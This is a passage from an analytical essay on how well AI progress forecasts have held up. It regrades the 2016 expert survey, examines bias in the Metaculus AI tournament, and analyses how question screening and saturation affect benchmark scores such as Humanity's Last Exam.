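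Levermore concludes that AI had progressed faster than expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. The researchers gave eight tasks at least an even chance of success, which implied about five successes, and AI achieved four. The failures were Angry Birds, StarCraft, laundry, and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. The researchers gave the other 24 tasks less than an even chance, which implied about four successes, and AI achieved six. The six were transcription, writing Python code, making a video of a scene from a new angle, answering open-ended questions, answering questions that have no settled answer, and explaining a program's moves in a game.

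A writer could argue that AI beats forecasts by quoting only the six surprises, or that AI researchers are prone to hype by quoting only the four failures, and either argument would be accurate about every task it mentioned.

Alexander, who also graded the list, found as many forecasts too early as too late. These were date questions, so in 2023 a task expected in 2026 could already count as an early arrival but not yet as a late one. This should have tilted the tally towards early arrivals, so the even split is slightly stronger evidence than it looks against the claim that AI progress keeps beating forecasts.

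The 2016 group may have been lucky. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that when researchers answered the same questions in 2022 and 2023, they gave later dates than the 2016 group for 15 of 18 comparable tasks.

### Disputes over what AI had done

The count of ten depends on many judgment calls, and Levermore's own 90% confidence interval ran from 7 to 15.

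The first version of the grading counted StarCraft as done because in 2019 AlphaStar, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, had ranked above 99.8% of human players. But the task was to beat the best players at least half the time, working from a video of the screen, and AlphaStar did neither. Levermore therefore changed the verdict to undone, although some readers thought AlphaStar could have beaten anyone if its developers had not limited how fast it could act. Levermore also accepted that ChatGPT could explain a program's moves in a game, which the first version had marked as undone. The total stayed at ten, but the Brier score rose to 0.21, mostly because the researchers had given the explaining task only about a 10% chance of being done so soon.

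School essays caused more argument, since many people would have called them an obvious use of ChatGPT. The task required high grades, and Levermore found no essay written entirely by AI that had earned them. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a reader described giving a history teacher a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, the survey's own example. The teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. Levermore thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released two weeks after the grading, would meet the standard. Alexander counted the essay as done in 2023, along with the same ten tasks as Levermore, for a total of 11. Counting the essay as done worsens the researchers' Brier score to 0.24, which is still better than the 0.29 they would have scored with dates 1.5 times later or sooner.

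Even the essay forecast was either exactly right or too slow, depending on which half of the survey we read. Alexander marvels that researchers in 2016 named the right year, 2023, and the people who gave dates did have a median of seven years. But the people who gave probabilities put only a 25% chance on the task becoming feasible within ten years. Grace and Salvatier's team combined the two groups and published 2026 as the date.

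Whether Codex, OpenAI's programming model, completed the Python code task depends on what counts as help. The survey's description allows the system only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. Codex had trained on a huge amount of public code, which surely included many sorting programs. Levermore took the restriction to cover only what someone gives the system when asking for the code, and so counted the task as done, but a stricter grader could reasonably have failed Codex.

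At least one task that both graders marked as undone could count as done. The task was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, and the researchers gave it a 10% chance within five years. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard test set, which is enough if "all Atari games" means that set.

### The tasks nobody attempts

The researchers were more confident about Angry Birds than about almost any other task on the list. In this game, the player catapults birds to knock down towers of blocks. Respondents who gave dates put a 90% chance on AI beating the best humans within six years, while those who gave probabilities put the same chance on ten years. By Alexander's grading, Angry Birds was the only task whose outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% range.

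Angry Birds seems unlikely to be harder than Go or poker, since its controls are simple and every shot produces a score, which suits a program that learns by trial and error. But most of the work on it came from a yearly contest with few entrants. In 2017 the best human entrant beat every program (TU Dresden, *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*). A year later, a student team's program came second among the programs (University of Bamberg, *BamBirds Flying High*, 2018). One person won a later contest with a copy of that team's program, which he had improved after finding a weakness in its published code (University of Bamberg, *BamBirds are vice champions*). The contest's organizers, quoted in the blog post *Angry AI Birds* (2022), reported that no program based on deep learning had ever reached the semi-final and that even the best programs played far worse than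 good human players.

None of this resembles the effort that DeepMind put into Go or StarCraft. The most likely explanation for the miss is that no major laboratory cared about Angry Birds. If so, the researchers may have been right, because they were forecasting what a well-funded laboratory *could* do in a year. Nobody can observe that directly, so Levermore and Alexander had to grade what laboratories had publicly done. Levermore notes that this probably makes the count too low.

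On a complete list, every task that nobody attempts counts as slow progress, which works against the selection effects that make AI look fast. This probably affected games most, because researchers' attention moved to language models soon after the survey. Forecasting when AI will do a task requires predicting what laboratories will find interesting as well as what they will be able to build.

The survey's good record depends partly on grading what AI had done, although the researchers were asked what it could do. A grader who tried to correct for this by adding the school essay, the Atari games, StarCraft and Angry Birds to Levermore's ten would get 14. That is about two standard deviations above the expected 9.35 and would suggest that the researchers were somewhat too cautious. However, this count is generous on every disputed task and keeps successes that a stricter grader would remove,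 such as Python code.

### Ten years after the survey

In 2023, Levermore couldn't score the forecasts of the researchers who gave probabilities, because the shortest period they considered was ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, so their ten-year forecasts can now be checked.

Respondents who gave ten-year probabilities expected about 12.9 of the 32 tasks to be feasible by 2026, which is the sum of their probabilities. Those who gave dates expected about 18.5, if we again draw straight lines between their dates. The second group thought 28 tasks were at least as likely as not to be feasible within ten years, while the first group thought so of only 16. The two questions are logically equivalent, so the difference comes entirely from how the team asked them. If 16 tasks had become feasible by 2026, the first group would have underestimated progress and the second would have overestimated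 it.

There is good evidence from the past two years that AI can now do two of the tasks it hadn't done in 2023. One is the 5-kilometer race. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot won a half-marathon for robots on April 19, 2026, in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. At that pace, 5 kilometers takes about 12 minutes, while the fastest humans need a little under 13. According to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026), the winner navigated the course on its own, and a remote-controlled robot of the same model finished about two minutes sooner. No robot raced the best humans directly, but the times leave little doubt that one would have won. ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports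 that another robot ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds in August.

The researchers who gave probabilities had put the chance of winning the 5-kilometer race within ten years at 30%, and those who gave dates had put it at 50%. Robotics was one of the areas where AI progress had seemed slow in 2023, but this milestone came slightly early.

On the public evidence, AI has not yet done the Angry Birds task. In *DeepPHY* (2025), a benchmark of physical reasoning in games, the best general-purpose model completed 41% of the Angry Birds levels, while a person with no special skill completed 65%. On the levels they did complete, some models earned as many stars as the person or slightly more. The models tested are now old and were not built for this game, so the result shows very little about what a laboratory could do if it tried. The task is still the survey's clearest overestimate of progress, since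 even the cautious half of respondents gave it a 90% chance of being done by now.

This regrading does not change the 2023 status of 19 tasks. They are the three kinds of translation, telephone banking, recognizing an object from one picture, reading aloud, the two mathematics tasks, Go with limited practice, StarCraft, unfamiliar computer games, the two Atari tasks, laundry, Lego, the two kinds of pop song, writing a bestseller, and working out the physics of a virtual world. AI has done at least 12 of the 32 tasks, counting Alexander's 11 successes and the race.

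Twelve is already close to the 12.9 that respondents who gave probabilities expected. If AI has since done more than one of the 19 unchecked tasks, which seems very likely, they underestimated progress, though perhaps not by much. Respondents who gave dates would be right if AI had done six or seven of the 19. Only a full regrading could show which group did better, and it would raise the same arguments about feasibility as the first grading.

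The survey's largest errors are probably among the unchecked tasks. Among respondents who gave dates, the median forecast was 35 years (2051) for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students, and 50 years (2066) for routinely proving theorems that top journals would publish. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and proved long-standing open conjectures in 2026, so the Putnam task has almost certainly become feasible, about 25 years ahead of the median. The theorem task is less certain because the AI must also choose which theorems to prove, but 2066 looks far too late.

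Mistakes of this size barely affect the count. The two tasks add two successes, and any two late tasks, such as Angry Birds and StarCraft, cancel them. They affect the Brier score more. The respondents who gave probabilities put the chance of AI doing each mathematics task within ten years at 5%, so each one that AI has done adds a squared error of 0.90, or about 0.03 when averaged over the 32 tasks.

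The theorem forecast was also better than the medians suggest. The researchers whose median was 50 years were very unsure, giving the task a 10% chance of becoming feasible within ten years and a 90% chance within 90. Their Putnam forecast is harder to defend, because they gave that task only a 10% chance of becoming feasible within 15 years.

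## The Metaculus tournament on benchmarks, computing power and papers

The researchers surveyed in 2016 were about right on total progress but misjudged which fields would advance. A Metaculus tournament that opened in December 2020 had a similar result, and its questions allow finer measurement. The forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and research papers, but their forecasts showed no clear bias when all the questions were pooled.

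### How the tournament worked

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the forecasts in July 2019 with a $100,000 contract, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2019). Hypermind ran the same questions in parallel. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of new papers in AI subfields, and economic indicators such as technology companies' share prices.

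Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) offered $50,000 in prizes and had three rounds of about 30 questions each, with horizons of six, 12 and 24 months. Some further questions with horizons of more than two years didn't count towards the prizes. Forecasters had to answer every question in a round to win a prize in it, so they couldn't win by answering only the easy ones.

By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. All 69 had fixed dates, which avoids the problem that made Olympiad gold look early. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) tested the forecasts on these questions for bias, using Metaculus' weighted combination of everyone's forecasts when each question closed. Questions closed between four months and two years before the answer came.

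### Finding the result's place in the forecast

A forecast of a number is a probability distribution, with some chance on every possible value. To test it, we take the result *x* and add up the probability that forecasters had put on values no higher than *x*:

position = *F*(*x*)

For example, COCO tests how well a model finds objects in photographs. The median forecast for the best score in January 2022 was 58.9, with three-quarters of the probability below 62.1. The actual record was 63.3, at position 0.93, meaning forecasters had given about a 7% chance to anything higher. On a few benchmarks a lower score is better, so Prieto reversed the scale for those to make a high position always mean faster progress than expected.

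If forecasts are unbiased and calibrated, a tenth of the results should fall below the forecasts' 10th percentile, half below the median, and so on. The results' positions within the forecasts are then spread evenly from 0 to 1. Too many positions fall near 1 when forecasters expect too little progress, and near 0 when they expect too much. Overconfident forecasters give ranges that are too narrow, so too many positions fall at both ends.

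Prieto used a standard statistical test to compare the 69 positions with an even spread and found no significant difference. The groups looked very different when separated. These are the average positions within each group, where 0.5 would mean no bias.

| Group | Resolved questions | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 0.63 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0.37 |
| Computing power | 10 | 0.24 |
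| Numbers of papers | 17 | 0.23 |
| All | 69 | 0.44 |

Prieto concluded that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated computing power and paper counts. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

### How opposite errors cancel

Suppose forecasters answer eight questions, and each result is scored by its position in their forecast distribution, where 0.5 is the median. The four results on benchmarks land at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the four on paper counts land at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Someone could correctly report that every result beat the median forecast by quoting only the benchmarks, or that every result fell short of it by quoting only the paper counts. A statistician who pools all eight will find no bias, because the positions are evenly spread and average 0.5, even though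 the forecasts were too low on benchmarks and too high on paper counts.

Meteorologists face the same problem when they check weather forecasts with a closely related test. Marzban, Wang and colleagues explain in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms* that a tilt in the positions usually indicates bias, but that a mixture of forecasts with different errors can also produce an even spread. Good forecasts should therefore produce an even spread, but seeing one doesn't prove that the forecasts are good.

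The tournament's pooled result depended on how many questions of each kind the organizers had written. The average position would have been almost exactly 0.5 without the 17 questions about papers, and 0.27 without the 32 about benchmarks. The second result would have been good evidence of AI hype. Nobody has a principled way to decide how many questions about papers should balance one about object detection.

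Even the pooled figures lean slightly towards overestimating progress. The average was 0.44, and if the 69 questions were independent, unbiased forecasters would get an average at least that far from 0.5 about 7% of the time. Fourteen results also fell in the lowest tenth of the forecast range, where unbiased forecasts would put about seven. So Prieto's pooled finding is better read as a failure to detect bias than as proof that there was none.

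### How strong is the benchmark result?

The 32 benchmark questions matter most for the early-arrival claim, but they are weaker evidence of bias than their number suggests. If we treat them as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average position is 0.52 to 0.74, which only just excludes 0.5. The questions cover only 13 tests and indices, though, and most of these were forecast for two or three dates. If we first average the positions for each test or index, the interval based on those 13 averages widens to 0.45 to 0.79, which includes 0.5.

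One of the 13, on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, is a special case because nobody beat the existing record, which was also the lowest value the website let people enter. Its position was therefore bound to be 0, however much probability the forecasters had put close to the record. Without it, the interval becomes 0.53 to 0.81. Prieto, asked about it after publishing, was about 80% confident that the Metaculus forecasts had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, which seems about right.

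Many of the underestimates were also tiny, and none was close to the 38-point miss on MATH. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing what is in a picture, the median forecast for June 2021 was 86.53% and the record was 86.78%. That quarter-point difference put the result at position 0.83 because forecasters were so sure that the record would barely change. A result's position shows which side of the forecast it fell on and how unlikely forecasters thought it was, but not whether the miss was large enough to matter.

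Prieto's notes suggest how these small misses came about. Forecasters watched a benchmark for weeks, saw no new record, and moved their forecasts closer to the current one. Then the question closed, and a few months later someone published a slightly better model, in line with the trend of the previous few years. On COCO, the forecasters expected almost no change by June 2021, and a new paper broke the record about a month after the question closed.

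If that explanation is right, the bias should be worst on the questions that resolved soonest, and it was. Benchmark results for June 2021 had an average position of 0.77, those for January 2022 had 0.65, and those for February 2023 had 0.47. The pattern was reversed in the 2022 tournament, where well-informed forecasters did well on the next year and expected too little progress after that. I wouldn't read much into either pattern, since each is based on a few benchmarks.

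Part of the difference arose because some of these benchmarks fell out of use. SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model can answer questions about short passages and recognize when a passage doesn't contain the answer. The record stayed at 90.94% from June 2021 to February 2023. That score was at position 0.88 on the first date, 0.35 on the second and 0.11 on the third, because forecasters kept expecting improvements that nobody submitted. Language models were improving quickly throughout that period, but their developers had moved on to other tests.

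The choice of benchmarks also reflects when the tournament was held. Seven of the 13 concerned images, five concerned language and one was the video game. MATH and MMLU, which produced the famous surprises, weren't among them. The forecasters underestimated progress more on images than on language, with average positions of 0.73 for images and 0.57 for language, so the tournament provides little evidence that they were especially likely to underestimate language models.

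### What the other questions measured

Prieto had doubts about concluding that AI does surprisingly well on tests while its resources and its effects on the world lag behind, mainly because some of the other questions had so little to do with AI progress.

Six of the ten questions on computing power concerned the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Two of the six were only about the United States' share of the list's total performance. Scientists mostly use these machines for numerical simulations, and Prieto noted that some of the fastest had no GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models. The list's total performance grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year between June 2021 and November 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the computing power used to train the most notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, mainly because companies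 built larger machines specifically for AI. A forecaster could therefore be quite wrong about the TOP500 even after correctly predicting how much computing power AI developers would have.

Two other questions asked how much graphics performance a dollar would buy. Forecasters expected about 69 points per dollar in January 2022, but the result was 23, the largest miss in the group. Prieto attributed this to supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners, neither of which was a lasting feature of AI. The remaining two questions, about the largest training run to date, are much more relevant. Their results were also below the median forecasts. By February 2023 the largest run had used about 31,700 petaFLOP/s-days of computation (one petaFLOP/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), against a forecast of 57,300. Only two of the ten questions therefore show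 forecasters overestimating something that bears directly on AI.

Researchers post many papers around conference deadlines, so a six-month paper count may reflect the calendar more than the growth of the field. Deadlines can't fully explain the errors, because forecasts over one and two years were also too high. Forecasters expected about 9,600 new preprints on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, but there were 8,066. They had expected exponential growth to continue, and it slowed. One slowdown across machine learning would have lowered the counts in several subfields at once, so the 17 questions amount to far fewer independent tests.

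A shortfall in papers would be weak evidence about capabilities even if paper counts perfectly measured research activity. Researchers can publish fewer papers than expected and still produce much better models, particularly if the important work moves into companies that publish less. The economic questions have a similar problem. The forecast for the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, was far too high mostly because the stock market fell in 2022.

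These objections weaken the case that forecasters overestimated AI, but they don't make the benchmark result stronger. They also mean that the tournament provides less evidence about AI as a whole than one would expect from its 69 resolved questions.

### An earlier count, and the age of the evidence

In July 2021, two years before Prieto's analysis, the forecaster Charles Dillon examined 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus and found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. The clearest evidence came from 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a stated date. The median forecasts implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent and the forecasts calibrated, there would be only a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. But the questions weren't independent, and the chance rises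 to 25% if it is calculated from the probabilities of more cautious forecasters (those at the 25th percentile).

The Brier score on these questions was 0.203, almost exactly the score expected from perfectly calibrated forecasters who gave the same probabilities. The lean therefore can't be seen from the score alone.

Another 16 questions had numerical answers, and progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight. Only two of the 16 results fell in the middle half of the forecast range, where about eight should have been, so these forecasters were overconfident.

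Dillon's other seven questions asked when something would happen, and six of the seven events came earlier than forecast. Dillon saw that this could be the same selection effect that made Olympiad gold look early, so reviewed all 41 date questions, including those still open. Forecasters had given 11 of the events at least a 25% chance of happening by the time of the review. Even on the lowest reading of their probabilities, they expected nearly six of the 11 to happen, and four had. Including the unresolved questions thus changes the result from six early arrivals out of seven to a slight shortfall. Three of the 30 events with lower chances had also happened, which is hard to judge without knowing exactly how low the chances were.

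Top forecasters and AI safety experts answered a smaller set of Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020, and Prieto found no evidence of bias in either direction in the 34 that had resolved. When Metaculus reviewed its AI record in 2023, it found the forecasts clearly better than chance, but too few questions had resolved since Dillon's analysis to repeat the check for bias.

All of this evidence is now old. Dillon's questions resolved by mid-2021. About 50 of the tournament's 69 answers date from before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the rest from the following February, a month before GPT-4. Prieto raised this objection in 2023, writing that the present already felt qualitatively different from the period the forecasts covered. Forecasters have since had several years of surprises to learn from, so their errors may have changed direction. But the type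 of question still seems to matter, since forecasts in the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed were too low for revenue and too high for public concern.

The tournament's longest questions, which Metaculus told entrants in 2020 might be the most important to answer, are only now coming due. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020) asks about an index of image recognition scores on December 14, 2026. The median forecast is 204, which looks high, because the index was at about 129 in February 2023 after rising eight points in 20 months. But people could revise their forecasts until February 2025, so a test that uses the final forecast, as Prieto's does, would measure how well they forecast less than two years ahead, although the question was meant to cover six.

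## Humanity's Last Exam, a test built from questions that models failed

The Metaculus forecasters predicted scores on existing benchmarks. The way a benchmark is built also affects how fast scores on it seem to rise, because builders often keep the questions that current models get wrong. "Humanity's Last Exam" describes doing this systematically, in enough detail for us to estimate how much apparent progress the screening created. The screening accounts for at most eight of the nearly 50 percentage points that the best score has gained.

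### How the makers chose the questions

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released the exam in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The subjects range from mathematics to chess and classical ballet. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in hummingbirds supports. Every question is either short-answer or multiple-choice, so a program can mark it.

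A program first tested each question on four leading models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1), and on two more if the question had no picture. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

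Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped improve the questions and narrowed them to about 6,000. The organizers chose a public set and a private set from these. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), they fixed the public set at 2,500 questions in April 2025, after removing errors that readers had reported and questions that models could easily answer by searching the web.

At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Within weeks, OpenAI's deep research, an agent that gathers and combines information before answering, reached 26.6% (Fortune, 2025). GPT-5 scored 25.3% later that year, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the exam's paper that *Nature* published. As of February 12, 2026, the record was 48.4%, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, according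 to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 50% in April 2026. A page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* gives its score as 56.8%, or 64.7% with web search and other tools. Scores at this level depend a lot on how the test is run. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that another Anthropic model scored 53% while refusing to answer 9% of the questions. The newest models have taken HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, adopted it in October. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, which isn't directly comparable to scores on the full exam.

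### How much progress screening can create

Models give different answers on different attempts, so a model can fail a question that it often gets right. Suppose a model answers a given question correctly with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If the makers keep only the questions that the model fails *k* times, its expected score on the finished test is

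E[*p*(1 − *p*)ᵏ] / E[(1 − *p*)ᵏ]

where E means the average over all the candidate questions. The bottom of the fraction is the share of candidates that survive the screening. The top is the share that survive and that the model then answers correctly.

Suppose a model can never answer 500 of 1,000 candidate questions, and answers each of the other 500 correctly 40% of the time. If the test makers try each question on the model once and keep the ones it fails, they keep all 500 of the first group and 300 of the second. When the model takes the test, it answers 40% of those 300 correctly, which is 120 questions out of 800, or 15%. It scored zero on the same questions during screening, so it appears to have improved by 15 points even though it hasn't changed.

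The table also shows how an improved model would do if it always answered the 500 easier questions correctly but still couldn't answer any of the others.

| Failures required | Questions kept | Same model's score | Improved model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 800 | 15% | 37.5% |
| 5 | 539 | 3% | 7% |

When five failures are required, the jump is only about 3%, because the model failed few of the surviving questions through bad luck alone. However strict the screening, the jump happens only once, since the unchanged model would score about the same every time it took the finished test. Screening therefore can't produce a long rise in scores.

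The last column shows that screening can also hide progress. The improved model gains 30 points on the full set of candidate questions but only about four on the strictly screened test. Strict screening removes the questions that models have half learned, where the next improvement would otherwise show up.

Phan and colleagues gave the finished Humanity's Last Exam to four of the models they had used to screen its questions. Those models had failed nearly all of the questions during screening, so their launch scores of 2.7% to 8.0% are an upper limit on the jump. Some of those marks probably came from guessing. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so random guessing on them could earn up to about 5% of the exam's total marks. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

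Screening could also create apparent progress by selecting questions that exploit weaknesses peculiar to the screening models. A new model with different weaknesses would score higher without being better overall. This doesn't seem to have happened much. DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't among the screening models, scored 8.5% on the questions without pictures. Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released after the exam came out, scored 7.8%, slightly below o1. The questions seem to have been hard for that generation of models in general. Measuring progress from o1's 8% already leaves out the jump, so the later rise to 56.8% needs another explanation.

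### Why screening lets wrong answers in

If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong. Such a question will therefore nearly always pass the screening, which removes most sound questions. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts, or 2,100 questions, had a wrong official answer. If all of them passed, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that got through.

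The 3% is invented, but the exam does contain many doubtful answers. Reviewers didn't have to check a solution fully if doing so would take more than five minutes. In the makers' final audit, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible. The 99 weren't a random sample, since they all had exact answers and needed several steps of reasoning. After others raised concerns about the exam, researchers at Alibaba checked and revised it (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, *HLE-Verified*, 2026).

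If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 85%, and Claude Mythos Preview's 56.8% would mean it correctly answered about two-thirds of the sound questions. Experts who audited six physics benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found flaws in all of them, which made models look substantially weaker than they were. So screening slightly exaggerates early progress on a test, but it also lets in errors that make later progress look smaller than it is.

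### The makers' own forecast

Screening makes a forecast wrong only if the forecaster ignores it, for instance by treating o1's 8% score as a measure of how much expert knowledge models had. About 80% of attempts to submit a question failed because the models answered too well. Some of those attempts may have been drafts of the same question, but the models clearly knew far more than their scores on the finished exam reflect.

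Phan and colleagues knew all this, and called the low scores "partially by design". Dan Hendrycks, a senior author of the paper, had also been the lead author of MATH and MMLU, and had already seen models reach high scores on both of those hard tests. The paper's authors wrote that it was "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy" by the end of 2025.

Models had not passed 50% by the deadline, at least by Live Science's count, since the record was still 48.4% six weeks later. They passed 50% within a few months. A looser count, one that included models with web search or scores on only the questions without pictures, might put the date earlier. The word "plausible" also doesn't specify a probability, so someone who thought the chance was 20% could have used it without being wrong. If we treat the prediction as a median forecast, it slightly overestimated progress.

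So the people who understood the screening best did not underestimate how fast scores would rise. But this is a single, vague forecast, so it can't show how forecasters did in general. People recorded many more precise forecasts for FrontierMath, a test of harder mathematics. This kind of screening also can't explain the earlier misses on MATH and MMLU, because their questions came from existing contests and exams.

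*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* omits the sentence about 50% from its discussion but keeps the warning that models quickly master benchmarks. *Nature* published that version in January 2026, when a prediction about the end of 2025 was out of date, so there was a good reason to cut it. But someone who reads only the published article won't find a forecast that was, if anything, too high.

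### How tests come into and go out of use

A low opening score can help promote a new test. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of work in fields such as chip design and finance, and called it truly frontier-level because the best model scored just 12%. The test may well be good, but its low starting score reflects the designers' aims as well as the models' abilities.

Testers can also make an existing benchmark harder by removing easy questions. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions, and Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solves the 30 easier ones, it would score 84% on the full set, so dropping them lowers its score by 12 points. Unlike the exam's screening, this rule should produce almost no jump on a retest, because it removes questions that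 models always get right and does not depend on a few unlucky failures.

Some designers look for failures on easy questions instead. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, chose questions partly for the "shock value" of a leading model failing them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on closely related versions. The test is a useful check on reliability, but choosing questions this way probably makes models look less reliable than they would on a random sample of easy questions.

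Once a test becomes popular, laboratories have a reason to train for it. The *Nature* version of the exam's paper lists models released after the exam separately, because their developers could see the questions. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with web search, it blocked known pages about the exam and used another model to look for copied answers. The exam's makers kept a private set of questions to detect such problems, but Scale AI's leaderboard page, last updated in August 2025, reported no scores on that set. Without those scores, it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from training on the public questions or on others like them.

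People stop using a test when it no longer separates the best models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its "legacy" evaluations, along with a subset of MATH and a harder version of MMLU. People may also drop a test on which nobody makes progress, though there is less evidence of this because they rarely write about a benchmark they have stopped using. A chart of the benchmarks that people still discuss can therefore show rapid progress even if scores barely move on many other tests.

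### What a study of 60 benchmarks found

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models from each other. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29, including 14 where it was very high.

They measured saturation by taking the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and dividing it by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. If the result is *R*, then

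saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty, and they count 0.7 or above as high. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they calculated the uncertainty as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions.

By this method, a test can count as highly saturated even though the best model gets half of it wrong. Suppose a test has 2,500 questions, and the best model scores 50% and the fifth-best 45%. The method treats the test as having 50 questions, which gives an index of 0.78. With all 2,500 questions, the index would be practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues checked this choice and found that it hardly changed the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. They also say that saturation need not mean mastery, so the finding that nearly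 half of benchmarks are saturated doesn't show that models have mastered them.

The 60 benchmarks were not a random sample either. The researchers began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major AI developers and kept only those that appeared in at least five reports. They added some from widely cited papers and others to fill gaps, and excluded any without a reasonably current leaderboard. These rules make sense for studying tests that people use, but they leave out most of the tests that people tried and dropped.

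The same rules make it hard to learn how quickly benchmarks saturate. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference small enough to be due to chance. New tests may saturate much faster than old ones did, or old tests that saturated quickly may have fallen out of use and never entered the sample.

Popularity had no clear effect on saturation once the researchers allowed for a benchmark's age. This is some evidence against the idea that laboratories saturate popular tests by training for them, but the comparison is weak because nearly all the benchmarks in the sample were popular. Keeping the test questions private didn't clearly reduce saturation either, though only eight of the 60 benchmarks did this. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

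### Tests that designers hoped would last

One could object that this selection is beside the main point, because if models quickly master a test that experts designed to last, that is itself evidence of fast progress. The original paper described Humanity's Last Exam as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", a phrase that the *Nature* abstract no longer includes. About 15 months after the launch, a model answered most of the questions correctly.

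This is largely right as an argument about progress. The makers were aiming well beyond the models of the time, since they recruited experts from more than 500 institutions and paid the most for the best questions. The rise in scores was about six times the largest that screening could have produced. Training on the public questions may have contributed, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the rise, because models from several companies improved.

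It is less convincing as an argument about how the speed of progress compares with earlier years. How long a test lasts depends on how quickly models improve and on how far ahead of them the designers aimed. An easy test in a slow period could last as long as a hard test in a fast one. To compare periods, we would need to measure the difficulty of old and new tests on the same scale.

The reply also doesn't show that forecasters were too cautious. Designers' hopes for a test aren't forecasts, and this test's designers, who called it the last of its kind, also thought models might score above 50% within a year. The exam is good evidence of fast progress on academic questions with short answers, but very weak evidence that anyone underestimated that progress.

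Even on those questions, progress has been uneven. HLE-Diamond has 500 questions that mainly test reasoning and 500 that mainly test knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning questions, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge questions. One likely reason is that practice on verifiable tasks improves reasoning, but a model probably can't learn how many tendons a hummingbird has without reading about them.

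## AI solutions to open mathematics problems, and the attempts nobody announces

Every question on Humanity's Last Exam has an official answer, so testers can report how many a model got wrong. Unsolved mathematics problems usually have no such record, because most failed attempts go unreported. A few groups have tried AI on large parts of the Erdős problems, a public list of open questions, and reported their failures too. They found success rates of a few percent, far lower than the announcements suggest. But unreported failures could not explain AI reaching a milestone that people had named in advance, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, years before most forecasters expected it.

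### Ten old solutions announced as new

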